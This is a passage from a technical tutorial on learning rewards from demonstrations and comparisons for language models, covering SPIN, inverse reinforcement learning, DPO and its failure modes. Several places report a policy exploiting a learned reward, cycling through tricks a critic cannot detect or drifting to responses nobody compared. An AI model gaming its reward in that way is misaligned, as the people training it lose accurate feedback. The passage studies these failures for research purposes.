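The learner wants the reward that makes a demonstration $y_E$ most probable. Replacing $\log Z$ in the log-likelihood with the formula above turns the search into a game between a reward and a policy:

$$\max_{r}\ \min_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{\beta}\Big( r(y_E) - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi}[r(y')] \Big) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Zeng and colleagues solve this by alternating two steps. They hold the policy fixed and change the reward so that demonstrations score higher and the policy's current responses score lower. Then they hold the reward fixed and retrain the policy on it, with the usual KL penalty.

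The reward step follows the likelihood gradient, which compares the demonstration with the average response of the optimal policy for the current reward. The learner does not have that policy yet, so *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) approximates it with the current policy.

Suppose the expert wrote "Sorry, tomorrow", and the learner starts from the reference policy with a reward of zero for all four replies. If each reply has its own reward and $\beta = 1$, the gradient is $1 - 0.40 = +0.60$ for the expert's reply, and −0.10, −0.25 and −0.25 for the others. Among those other three, the reward falls most for the replies that the model writes most often.

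With many demonstrations, the updates stop when the model writes each response as often as the experts do. If the reward can take any value for any response, the final policy is therefore the same one supervised fine-tuning would reach with unlimited data. Every policy with the same support as the reference policy is optimal for some reward, namely $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, so requiring the policy to be optimal doesn't exclude any of them.

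Any advantage over supervised fine-tuning must therefore have another source. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to continue text that experts started, but in use the model continues its own text, where an early mistake can lead to situations that no demonstration covers. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own responses, and both Zeng and colleagues and Cai and colleagues expect it to generalise better for this reason. The reward model may also learn general features of good responses that it can apply to new ones.

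### From guided cost learning to SPIN

The idea comes from robotics. In guided cost learning, which Finn, Levine and Abbeel introduced in 2016, the learner trains a policy alongside the reward and estimates $Z$ from that policy's trajectories. Because the policy is never quite optimal, each trajectory gets an importance weight proportional to $e^{r}$ divided by the policy's probability of producing it. The weights become more equal as the policy improves. According to Wu and colleagues, this worked for robots controlled by small neural networks.

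They also show that the method is equivalent to training a classifier to tell demonstrations from the policy's own behaviour. For a trajectory $\tau$, the classifier's probability that it is a demonstration is

$$D(\tau) = \frac{e^{r(\tau)}/Z}{e^{r(\tau)}/Z + \pi(\tau)}.$$

This is why many later papers call the approach adversarial. The policy tries to produce behaviour that the classifier mistakes for a demonstration.

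SPIN (2024), short for self-play fine-tuning, brought a simpler version to language models. It has no separate reward model. In round $t$, the current model $\pi_t$ writes a response $y'$ to each prompt, and training then minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_E)}{\pi_t(y_E)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y')}{\pi_t(y')} \right).$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model with the demonstration as the winner and the model's own response as the loser. The reward is the log ratio of a response's probability under the new model to its probability under the old one, and $Z$ cancels because only the difference between the two responses' rewards matters. The new model then becomes $\pi_{t+1}$ and generates the responses for the next round.

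The full procedure keeps a separate reward model. Siliang Zeng and Mingyi Hong, who co-wrote the tutorial, had worked on this approach in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2025). The procedure also uses the Bradley-Terry loss, because a learner maximizing the plain difference in rewards could increase it without limit while the policy is held fixed. Unlike SPIN, the procedure then trains the policy by reinforcement learning, using new responses that the reward model scores during training.

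### Two rounds on the same data

Zeng and colleagues compared the two methods on a version of Mistral-7B (7 billion parameters) that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat, a collection of dialogues. Both methods reused UltraChat's responses as demonstrations. The researchers tested the resulting models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with follow-ups. A language model grades the answers on a ten-point scale.

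| Model | First question | Follow-up | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.66 | 5.09 | 5.37 |
| SPIN, round one | 6.75 | 5.56 | 6.16 |
| SPIN, round two | 3.18 | 3.41 | 3.29 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning, round one | 6.71 | 5.96 | 6.33 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning, round two | 7.01 | 6.19 | 6.60 |

Both methods got more out of demonstrations the model had already seen. After one round they were close, with SPIN slightly ahead on first questions. The large gap in round two is mostly due to SPIN falling far below the starting model. A drop that large could come from poor settings, and Zeng and Hong were testing their own method against a rival on a small benchmark.

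Cai and colleagues independently saw a similar decline, though not in every case. They ran three rounds of a method much like SPIN, sampling one response per question and training directly on pairs that favoured the expert's answer. On arithmetic puzzles, accuracy fell from 40.4% in round one to 32.5% in round two and 32.2% in round three. On poetry, the score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model dropped from 48.6 to 10.3 in round two, but a 3-billion-parameter model reached its best score in round three.

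Part of the risk is in the mathematics. With unlimited data and a flexible model, the Bradley-Terry loss has an exact solution, in which the reward is the logarithm of how much more often the expert writes a response than the current model does. Write $\pi_E$ for the expert's policy. One round of SPIN then gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y) \left(\frac{\pi_E(y)}{\pi_t(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

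Suppose the expert apologises in 60% of replies and the model in 50%. The table shows how often the model apologises if training solves each round exactly.

| $\beta$ | After round one | After round two |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 58% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 98% | about 0% |

Each round multiplies the gap in log-odds between the model and the expert by $1 - 1/\beta$. The model therefore matches the expert after one round when $\beta = 1$, and overshoots by more each round when $\beta < 0.5$. Real training stops well before the exact solution, so overshooting is only one possible cause of the collapse in round two.

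A related problem can arise with a separate reward model. Once the policy matches the expert, a reward fitted only to the policy's latest responses is flat, because those responses no longer differ from the expert's. Retraining on this flat reward, with a penalty for leaving the original reference policy, would return the policy to where it started. The reward model therefore has to build on earlier rounds, either by changing in small steps or by keeping old rejected responses in its training data.

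Zeng and colleagues also combined demonstrations with human-style comparisons. They tested the reward models on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the preferred response above the rejected one. Accuracy was 71.2% with comparisons alone and 72.6% when they added pairs that each contained a demonstration and a model response. On reasoning questions, accuracy rose from 69.2% to 76.8%. So the extra pairs contained some information that the comparisons lacked, at least about reasoning.

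### Learning to reason from demonstrations

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. If a demonstration contains only the answer, supervised fine-tuning would have to add up the probabilities of every chain of reasoning that leads to it, which Cai and colleagues point out is another sum too large to compute. Rewarding the answer avoids this sum, because the learner only has to sample some reasoning and score the resulting answer.

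RARO uses one language model as both policy and critic. The policy answers questions, and the critic reads each answer next to an expert's and tries to identify the expert's. The critic earns a reward when it is right, and the policy earns one when the critic picks the policy's answer instead. RARO does not estimate $Z$ explicitly because it uses the current policy in place of the optimal one.

Cai and colleagues derived the method for a critic that judges one answer at a time. They found that its judgments became guesses as the policy approached the expert, which made the reward noisy, so they switched to judging answers in pairs. The switch improved accuracy on maths problems from 36.9% to 41.3%, but the final method no longer follows exactly from the likelihood.

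Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, train a separate critic to classify the reasoning itself. The reward is the critic's log-odds that the reasoning is good, and the method again does not estimate $Z$. The critic can score every token, every fifteenth token or only the last one. Scoring only the last token worked best in seven of nine combinations of model and test. Scoring every token gave more detailed feedback but made training unstable. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, one model reached 85.8% when only the last token was scored and 38.4% when every token was.

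The table compares the two methods to supervised fine-tuning on the same demonstrations and to reinforcement learning in which each answer can be checked for correctness. The first two rows come from Cai and colleagues, and the others come from Fanconi and colleagues.

| Test | Model | Supervised fine-tuning | Learned reward | Correctness check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
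| DeepMath (harder maths) | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 70.1% | 85.8% | 89.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 47.2% | 43.3% | 48.4% |

The last row is the worst result for Fanconi and colleagues' method, which beat supervised fine-tuning in seven of their nine comparisons. In these tests, the learned reward never does quite as well as a correctness check, but it can be used where no check exists, as with poetry. Cai and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge poems, and it chose the trained model's poem over the published one 25% of the time, compared with 5.9% after supervised fine-tuning.

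Wu and colleagues' method, rePIRL, is the closest to guided cost learning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet generated the demonstrations, four solutions for each of 7,000 maths and 7,000 coding problems. The policy also generates four solutions per problem, and the reward update weights each by $e^{r}$ divided by its probability.

These weights can be extremely uneven. If two solutions have the same reward but log-probabilities of −50 and −60, the less likely one gets $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times the weight. Their choice rule has no reference policy and so counts every string equally. The larger weight is correct under this rule because each unlikely string in the sample has to represent many more that the policy did not write, but it also lets one odd solution dominate an update.

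In the main experiments, rePIRL outperformed reinforcement learning with a correctness check alone. The average score on five maths tests rose from 31.7% to 33.5% for a model with 3 billion parameters and from 38.4% to 41.6% for one with 4 billion. On coding, the gains were 3.6 and 4.3 points. The policy in these runs was trained on both the learned reward and the correctness check, with the check weighted 10 to 20 times as heavily, so the results show that demonstrations can add to a check. In a smaller experiment, Wu and colleagues removed the check from the policy's reward, and the 3-billion-parameter model still improved on Math-500 by 13.6% over its untrained version.

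### Responses the model never writes

The reward update directly uses only demonstrations and responses the model has written. The network assigns rewards to all other responses by generalising from these. If one of those rewards is too high, the update does not correct it until the policy finds the response and starts to exploit it. The response is then used as a rejected option, which lowers its reward.

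This self-correction works only if the learner can still identify the kinds of answers it rejected earlier. When Cai and colleagues trained their critic only on recent answers, the policy cycled through tricks that the critic could no longer detect. The critic's judgements eventually stopped being useful, and accuracy on maths problems was 35.4%, compared with 41.3% for their full method, which fills half of the critic's training examples with answers from earlier in training.

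The correction also stops when training ends. Someone who reuses the final reward to train a different model has no protection against responses that the original policy never found. Even during training, Fanconi and colleagues saw the learned reward keep rising in some runs while accuracy did not.

The evidence on reuse is encouraging so far. Wu and colleagues froze their reward and used it to train a new model on a different set of maths problems, with no correctness check. The new model did about as well as one trained with the check. Fanconi and colleagues used their rewards to pick the best of 16 responses, including on tests the reward had not been trained for, and accuracy improved in all 18 combinations they tried. But picking from 16 ordinary responses is a mild test, because it never leads the model to write anything unusual. Both studies also used only questions with a correct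 answer, where large errors in the reward are easy to notice.

### Good responses on the rejected side

The procedure treats every demonstration as better than the model's response, even when the two are equally good. If the texts are identical, the update that raises the demonstration's reward cancels the one that lowers the response's. If only the wording differs, the updates still cancel on average, provided that the experts and the model use each wording equally often. They do not cancel when the experts have a recognisable style, because the reward model can then distinguish demonstrations from responses by their greetings or formatting, and the policy learns to copy those features.

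Fanconi and colleagues measured how much this matters by moving the model's solution to the accepted side whenever its final answer agreed with the expert's. On GSM8K, a model with 3 billion parameters reached 56% with this change and 31% without it. The correlation between the reward and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.47. When they also put expert solutions with deliberate errors on the rejected side, so that style was no longer a reliable clue, the correlation rose to 0.54.

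Wu and colleagues use a similar remedy, counting the model's correct solutions as extra demonstrations. Both remedies need a final answer to compare or check, but two replies to the professor can be equally good without sharing one.

RARO lets its critic declare a tie between the expert's answer and the policy's, an option that works for any text. In the maths experiments, the critic received 1 for picking the expert's answer, 0 for picking the policy's and 0.55 for a tie, so a tie was the better choice when the critic had less than a 55% chance of picking correctly. The policy received 0.6 for a tie, which rewarded it for answers the critic could not distinguish from the expert's. After about 150 training steps, the critic declared a tie in roughly 70% of cases. Removing the tie option lowered accuracy from 41.3% to 38.6%.

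A tie means that the critic cannot distinguish the policy's answer from the expert's. If the policy's answer is better than the expert's but recognisably different, the critic still earns its full reward by picking the expert's.

### Options the writer never considered

The procedure assumes that the expert chose from everything the model could write. When the expert's real menu was smaller, the model's responses include options that the expert never turned down.

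Suppose there are three possible replies to the professor. An apology has reward 1, an offer to meet has reward 2 and an excuse has reward 0, with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and $\beta = 1$. The experts would prefer the offer to meet, but none of them thinks of it, so they write an apology 87% of the time and an excuse 13% of the time.

At first, the model proposes a meeting in 30% of its replies. This is the best reply, but it appears only as a rejected option, so every update lowers its reward and the policy gradually stops writing it. The learner correctly infers that an apology is one unit better than an excuse, but it gives proposing a meeting the lowest reward. Sampling more responses makes this error occur more reliably. SPIN has the same problem because it also treats the model's responses as rejected options.

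The learner made the same mistake when the café had run out of large cups. The consequences can be worse here because the learner also trains the model. Training removes any good idea the experts lack from the model's responses, so those responses no longer provide the evidence that would reveal the mistake.

None of these experiments measures how often this happens. In many of them the demonstrator was another language model, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-5, whose possible responses probably overlap a great deal with the policy's. The tests also mostly score correctness, which doesn't depend on whether the demonstrator considered the alternatives. GSM8K has solutions written by people, but a wrong solution to one of its problems is a poor option whether or not they thought of it.

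The poetry experiment used human writers and had no correct answers, but its assumed menu is plainly wrong. Cai and colleagues took about 40,000 published poems and had GPT-5 write a prompt to fit each one. The poets never saw these prompts, so they could not have been choosing among possible responses to them. The results suggest that the reward can still teach a model to write more like published poets, but the reward is weak evidence of what those poets would have preferred.

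A learner could find out whether the offer to meet is better than the apology by asking an expert to choose between them. Both replies would then certainly be on the menu, and the expert could choose the offer, which nobody had thought of.

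## Comparing two responses so that the normalising constant cancels

When an expert chooses between two displayed replies, the learner knows the menu. In the earlier example, an offer to meet the professor was one unit better than an apology, but learning from demonstrations gave it the lowest reward because no expert thought of it. If the same experts see both replies, they choose the offer $\sigma(1) = 73\%$ of the time at $\beta = 1$, and the learner recovers the correct gap of one unit. The Bradley-Terry model sums over only the two displayed replies, so the other replies the experts could have written don't affect the result.

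The 73% figure is based on the assumption that the experts judge by reward alone. Zeng and colleagues derive the comparison probability from the softmax rule with a reference policy, using IIA to narrow the menu to two responses. Each response therefore keeps its reference probability as a weight, and the weights cancel only if they are equal. With the earlier reference probabilities of 0.5 for the apology and 0.3 for the offer, the experts would choose the offer only 62% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model omits these weights, which is reasonable if an unusual reply is as easy to pick as a common one once both are on the screen.

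### The full menu returns with the policy

Developers use the learned reward to train a policy that can write any string of tokens, so the reward must be defined for every string, including those no labeller has seen. Rawat (2026) points out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that comparisons determine reward differences only among the responses they cover.

Suppose labellers compare an apology with an excuse, and an offer to meet with a request to drop the assignment. However many judgements they make, the learner finds out only the reward gap within each pair, not whether the offer has a higher reward than the apology. Comparing a reply from one pair with a reply from the other would settle that. But linking $n$ responses in this way takes at least $n - 1$ different pairs, and there are about $10^{511}$ possible replies of 100 tokens. The reward model therefore has to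 estimate the remaining reward gaps from features that responses share.

Comparisons also don't determine the overall level of the rewards, but the optimal policy doesn't depend on it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by an amount $f(x)$ that depends on the prompt $x$ but not the response. Equivalent rewards predict the same comparisons, since $f(x)$ cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's. They also have the same optimal policy, because the factor $e^{f(x)/\beta}$ cancels between the numerator of the softmax rule and $Z$, just as a constant added to all the commuter's rewards did. The policy divides probability among responses to the same prompt, so it depends only on the differences between their rewards.

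### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues used this freedom to train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Their method, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), starts from the softmax rule with a reference policy and solves it for the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x, y) = \beta \Big( \log Z(x) + \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \Big).$$

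Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, but it is the same for every response to the prompt. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, subtraction removes it:

$$r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}.$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs nothing but this difference. Putting it into the log-likelihood of a comparison gives the DPO loss:

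$$-\log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right).$$

SPIN uses the same loss, with a demonstration as the preferred response. Computing the loss requires the probabilities of two responses under two models, and each probability requires only sums over the vocabulary.

We can check this with the student's two-word replies. At $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy gives "Sorry, tomorrow" a probability of 0.74 and "Busy, tomorrow" 0.17, while the reference policy gives them 0.40 and 0.25. The logarithms of the ratios of optimal to reference probability are 0.62 and −0.38, which differ by 1, the true reward gap between the two replies.

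Each training step moves the policy's parameters in the direction

$$\beta\, \sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)\, \big( \nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x) \big),$$

where $\hat r = \beta \log(\pi / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the *implicit reward*. The step raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's, and it is large when the policy currently ranks the two the wrong way round. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, a version without this weighting could make the language model degenerate.

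The implicit reward's normalising constant is $\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \cdot \pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) = \sum_y \pi(y) = 1$, provided the reference policy can produce every response the policy can. DPO therefore selects the reward with $Z(x) = 1$ from each family of equivalent rewards. Rafailov and colleagues prove under mild assumptions that every family has such a member, so the method does not restrict which preferences the learner can represent.

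Rawat works through an example with $\beta = 0.5$ in which the owner of an engine can keep or replace it. The mileage corresponds to the prompt.

| Mileage | Action | True reward | Implicit reward of the optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | keep | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Low | replace | −0.50 | −1.26 |
| High | keep | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| High | replace | −0.50 | −0.40 |

The implicit reward gives the correct gap between the actions at each mileage, 1.5 units at low mileage and 0.7 at high mileage. It can mislead when used to compare different mileages, since it makes keeping a worn engine look slightly better than keeping a fresh one. Similarly, DPO's rewards can rank two replies to the same email but not replies to different emails, which would require absolute rewards.

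### A policy that fits the data and writes something else

DPO's derivation assumes that the policy is exactly optimal for some reward. The loss does not enforce this, because it evaluates the policy only at the displayed responses. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) constructs a small example of what can go wrong, which Zeng and colleagues repeat in their tutorial. The example has three possible responses, and the only data are a comparison in which $y_1$ beats $y_2$.

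| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A policy with the lowest possible DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Exact optimum with the KL penalty | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Write $a$ and $b$ for the policy's probabilities of $y_1$ and $y_2$. The reference probabilities are equal and cancel, so the DPO loss is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{a}{b}\right) = \log\left(1 + \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right).$$

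It falls to zero when $b = 0$, whatever positive value $a$ has. The probability of $y_3$ does not appear in the formula, so a policy can produce $y_3$ 90% of the time and still fit the data perfectly. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty rules this out, because the reference policy gives $y_3$ zero probability.

Xu and colleagues prove in general that every policy obtained by fitting a reward model to the comparisons and then optimising it exactly also minimises the DPO loss. They also prove that some policies that minimise the DPO loss are not obtained this way.

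The same problem arises when the data are not one-sided. Suppose 80% of labellers prefer $y_1$ and 20% prefer $y_2$. At $\beta = 1$ the loss is lowest when $a$ is four times $b$. The probabilities 0.8, 0.2 and 0 satisfy this, and so do 0.08, 0.02 and 0.9. More comparisons of $y_1$ with $y_2$ would not distinguish these policies.

The zero in the reference policy makes the contrast sharper than it would be for a language model, which gives every string some probability. If the reference probabilities are instead 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, a policy with probabilities of 0.1 for $y_1$ and 0.9 for $y_3$ is optimal for a reward that puts $y_3$ above $y_1$ by $\beta \log 445.5 = 6.1\beta$. Reinforcement learning reaches this policy only if the reward model overrates $y_3$ by that much. At $\beta = 0.1$, an error of 0.61 reward units is enough. A separate reward model therefore gives some protection,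 but how much depends on its predictions for responses that nobody compared.

Xu and colleagues also tested this on small neural networks, using eight prompts and eight possible responses and omitting many responses from the comparisons. DPO raised the probability of one omitted response from 0.11 to 0.23. The separate reward model also overrated some omitted responses, but reinforcement learning with the KL penalty kept their probabilities low and found the best responses.

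In Xu and colleagues' experiments with language models, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, beat DPO on every task. On one set of dialogues, GPT-4 rated PPO's output better in 42% of cases and DPO's better in 30%, with ties in the rest. Xu and colleagues had tuned PPO's settings, and the gap might be smaller without that tuning. We also cannot tell from these results how much of the gap comes from unseen responses.

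### Where the probability goes

During DPO training, the preferred response often becomes less likely. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that the loss depends only on the margin between the two responses, and that in practice both probabilities tend to fall, the rejected one further. Suppose both responses start with a probability of 0.10, and training lowers the preferred one to 0.05 and the rejected one to 0.001. At $\beta = 1$, the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.02, even though the preferred response is now half as likely and the total probability of all other responses has risen from 0.80 to 0.949.

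A drop in the preferred response's probability is not always a bad sign. In the example of the three replies, the apology beats the excuse, but the offer to meet is better than both. The optimal policy at $\beta = 1$ writes the apology 36% of the time, down from 50%, because it writes the offer more often. But comparing the apology with the excuse doesn't show where the probability should go.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls the fall in the preferred response's probability *likelihood displacement*, and reports cases in which the probability moved to responses with the opposite meaning. This could make a model less safe when the researchers used DPO to train it to refuse unsafe requests.

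The danger is greatest when the two displayed responses are similar. If two refusals of the same request differ by only a few words, lowering the probability of the losing one also suppresses features it shares with the winner, and a model that becomes less likely to refuse may comply instead. The researchers scored this similarity using the model's internal representations of the two responses. Removing high-scoring pairs from the training data prevented the damage. Lambert cautions that the practical effect of displacement in general is still not well known.

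### Three remedies and their costs

In *online DPO*, the model writes new responses throughout training and a labeller or another model compares them, which catches drift after it begins. If the model in the three-response example writes $y_1$ 10% of the time and $y_3$ 90% of the time, 18% of its sampled pairs contain one of each. If $y_3$ is bad, it soon loses a comparison and its probability falls. Zeng and colleagues suggest online sampling when the comparisons no longer resemble what the model writes. However, online sampling requires new judgements during training and does not test responses that the current model never produces. If a reward model supplies the judgements, its errors on unfamiliar text also become a problem again.

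Another option is to add a supervised loss, $-\log \pi(y_w)$, which falls as the policy gives the preferred response a higher probability. In the three-response example, the combined loss is lowest only when $y_1$ has probability 1. ORPO, which Lambert describes as inspired by DPO, includes a similar term that favours the preferred response.

The added supervised term treats the winner as a demonstration, so it raises the probability of that response relative to every other string. If the apology beat the excuse, the term also lowers the probability of the offer to meet, even though no labeller rejected it. Developers may accept this if they trust the preferred responses to be good in themselves. But the learner is then assuming again that the labeller chose the winner from the full menu.

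The remaining option is to collect comparisons with better *coverage*. Zeng and colleagues advise against DPO when the comparisons cover the possible responses poorly. No data set contains more than a tiny fraction of the possible strings, so taken literally, this advice would rule out DPO for every language model. A workable standard is that the comparisons should include the kinds of responses that the model is likely to write before and after training. In Rafailov and colleagues' recipe, developers sample both responses from the reference policy. If they instead reuse comparisons of other models' responses, they first train the reference policy to imitate the preferred ones.

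According to Lambert, work around the release of the open model Tülu 3 in November 2024 suggested that some of the compared responses should come from the model in training. The developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, instead took all preferred responses from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and all rejected ones from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion. This fits a theory called *delta learning*, which holds that the difference in quality within a pair matters more than where the responses came from. The method's success suggests that models can generalise from comparisons of text they did not write, at least when one response is clearly better, but it does not rule out drift when the difference is subtle.

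Lambert judges that reinforcement learning does slightly better overall than DPO and its variants in controlled comparisons. Many developers of leading models still use these simpler methods because they make it easy to try different data, and the choice of data often matters more than the algorithm.

### DPO's implicit reward as a reward model

A policy trained with DPO can also score responses, using $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares this implicit reward with an ordinary reward model, which computes a score from the language model's internal representation of the whole response. Both kinds started from the same six language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and learned from the same comparisons with the same Bradley-Terry loss. The table shows how often each kind ranked a new pair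 correctly.

| Training data | Test data | Ordinary reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | similar chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | chat, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | similar maths | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | maths in a different form | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

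The implicit reward is much less accurate when responses are reworded without changing their meaning. In a more controlled test, the researchers wrote four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, and trained both kinds of reward to prefer agreement. Both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the ordinary reward model was right every time, while the implicit reward was right about 2% of the time. Random guessing would have scored 50%, so training had made the implicit reward favour paraphrases that disagreed.

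This happens because the policy's probabilities must still add to one, even though $Z$ has cancelled from the comparison. As in supervised fine-tuning, raising the probability of "sorry" at some point in a reply lowers that of "apologies" there, so the implicit reward of a reply with "apologies" can fall although the two replies mean the same thing. An ordinary reward model has no such constraint and can raise the reward of both replies. Razin and colleagues prove an extreme case for one-token responses with the internal representations held fixed, in which the implicit reward ranks pairs of tokens absent from the training data no better than chance, however long training continues.

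The implicit reward did better on maths and code after training on chat, and Razin and colleagues leave the reason for future work. They argue that a policy can recognise good responses without first learning to write them, contrary to one popular explanation for the implicit reward's weaknesses. They trained models to recognise a *Hamiltonian cycle*, a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once. On new networks, the implicit reward was right 99.3% of the time, but the same model wrote no correct cycles.

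This is possible because the implicit reward depends on how much a response's probability has changed, not on the probability itself. If training raises a response's probability from one in a billion to one in a million, its implicit reward rises by $6.9\beta$, but the model still almost never writes it. High accuracy on pairs is therefore no evidence that a DPO policy has not drifted to other responses.

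### More than two responses on display

Labellers can also pick the best of several displayed responses or rank them all. The menu is still known, and $Z$ still cancels when Rafailov and colleagues extend DPO to rankings. But the learner now relies on IIA to interpret the choice, and IIA may fail when several responses give the same answer in different words.

*RLHF and IIA* tested this with one question, "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 usually gave a short answer and GPT-4 a more informative one. The researchers trained one reward model on 800 pairs, each with one response from GPT-3.5 and one from GPT-4, and another on 800 lists, each with one response from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. They also used GPT-4 to simulate the labellers, prompting it to choose as someone who wanted a concise answer in 30% of cases and as someone who wanted to learn more in the other 70%. It picked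 a GPT-4 response about 70% of the time, both from pairs and from the longer lists.

The reward model trained on pairs agreed with the labellers on about 70% of test pairs and almost always scored GPT-4's response higher. The model trained on lists of four agreed with them on fewer than 50% and tended to score GPT-3.5's response higher.

When labellers compare pairs, GPT-4 wins 70% to 30%, so its reward should be higher by $\log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$. When they choose from lists of four, three similar GPT-4 responses split the 70% and get about 23% each, while the single GPT-3.5 response keeps its 30%. A softmax over the four responses then fits best when GPT-3.5's reward is higher by $\log(0.30/0.233) = 0.25$, even though the labellers' preferences have not changed.

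A learner that assumes IIA expects equally good responses to win equally often, so it expects a kind of answer to win in proportion to the space it takes up on the list. GPT-4's answers filled 75% of each list and won only 70% of the time, which made them look worse than average. *RLHF and IIA* proves a more general result for lists that a language model generates at random, when there are two kinds of answer and each labeller cares only about the kind. Suppose 80% of the generated responses are of the more popular kind. The paper's formula gives the share of labellers who must prefer that kind for the learned reward to favour it:

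| Responses on the list | Support needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 60% |
| 4 | 66% |
| 8 | 76% |

A simple majority is enough with pairs, but the requirement rises towards 80% with longer lists, so a model that already writes mostly popular answers makes the error more likely. The same result holds for DPO.

Even with pairwise comparisons, some methods give results that depend on how many wordings each kind of answer has. *Inclusive learning*, which aims for a policy that serves a whole population, uses $\log \pi(y)$ as the reward, without dividing by the reference policy. Suppose 60% of people prefer one kind of answer, which has 10 wordings, and 40% prefer another, which has 100. The comparisons make each wording of the first kind 1.5 times as likely as each wording of the second. Before any pull towards the reference policy, the first kind then gets a total probability of $15/115 =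 13\%$. DPO avoids this problem because its ratios are relative to the reference policy. If that policy writes the first kind 80% of the time, DPO at $\beta = 1$ raises the share to 86%.

### Which comparisons to collect

The GPT-4 error disappears if labellers judge pairs with different answers, or lists in which each answer appears once. Pairs that differ in meaning also reduce the risk of likelihood displacement. Some pairs should contain the model's own recent responses, so that labellers can reject anything it has drifted towards. This method requires deciding which responses count as the same answer, which is easier for a question about a Nobel Prize than for a letter of apology.

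Splitting a choice from a list into pairs does not help. Picking the GPT-3.5 response from a list of four yields three pairs in which GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4, whereas picking a GPT-4 response yields only one pair in which GPT-4 beats GPT-3.5. On average, GPT-3.5 wins 0.9 pairs per list and GPT-4 wins 0.7, so the learner arrives at the same wrong gap of 0.25. A full ranking does contain the missing information, because labellers who want an informative answer would place all three GPT-4 responses above the GPT-3.5 one. GPT-4 would then win 70% of the pairs that the ranking implies.

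Even with ideal pairs, no reward can match the majority's preferences when those preferences form a cycle. Zeng and colleagues give an example in which three people rank three replies from best to worst. The first person's ranking is extension, apology, meeting; the second's is meeting, extension, apology; and the third's is apology, meeting, extension. Two of the three people therefore prefer the apology to the meeting, two prefer the meeting to the extension, and two prefer the extension to the apology. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gives all three replies the same reward, although nobody is indifferent between any of them.

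*Nash learning from human feedback* replaces the single reward with a learned probability that people prefer one response to another. It then looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, setting aside the usual penalty for departing from the reference policy. Zeng and colleagues report that, on a summarisation task, the output of a model trained this way won 59.8% of comparisons against the same model trained with ordinary RLHF.

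## Making the normalising constant computable

DPO removes $Z$ by subtracting one response's reward from another's, so it needs pairs of responses. Developers often have only single responses with scores, such as programs scored by the share of tests they pass. Training directly on these scores requires a value for $Z$, and several methods from 2025 and 2026 provide one.

Most of these methods take the reward as given and train a policy on it, so they address only the problem of a menu too large to sum over. Their menu is everything the reference policy can write, regardless of which options a human writer might have considered.

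They start from the same equation as DPO, the softmax rule solved for the policy's log ratio:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = r(x, y) - \beta \log Z(x).$$

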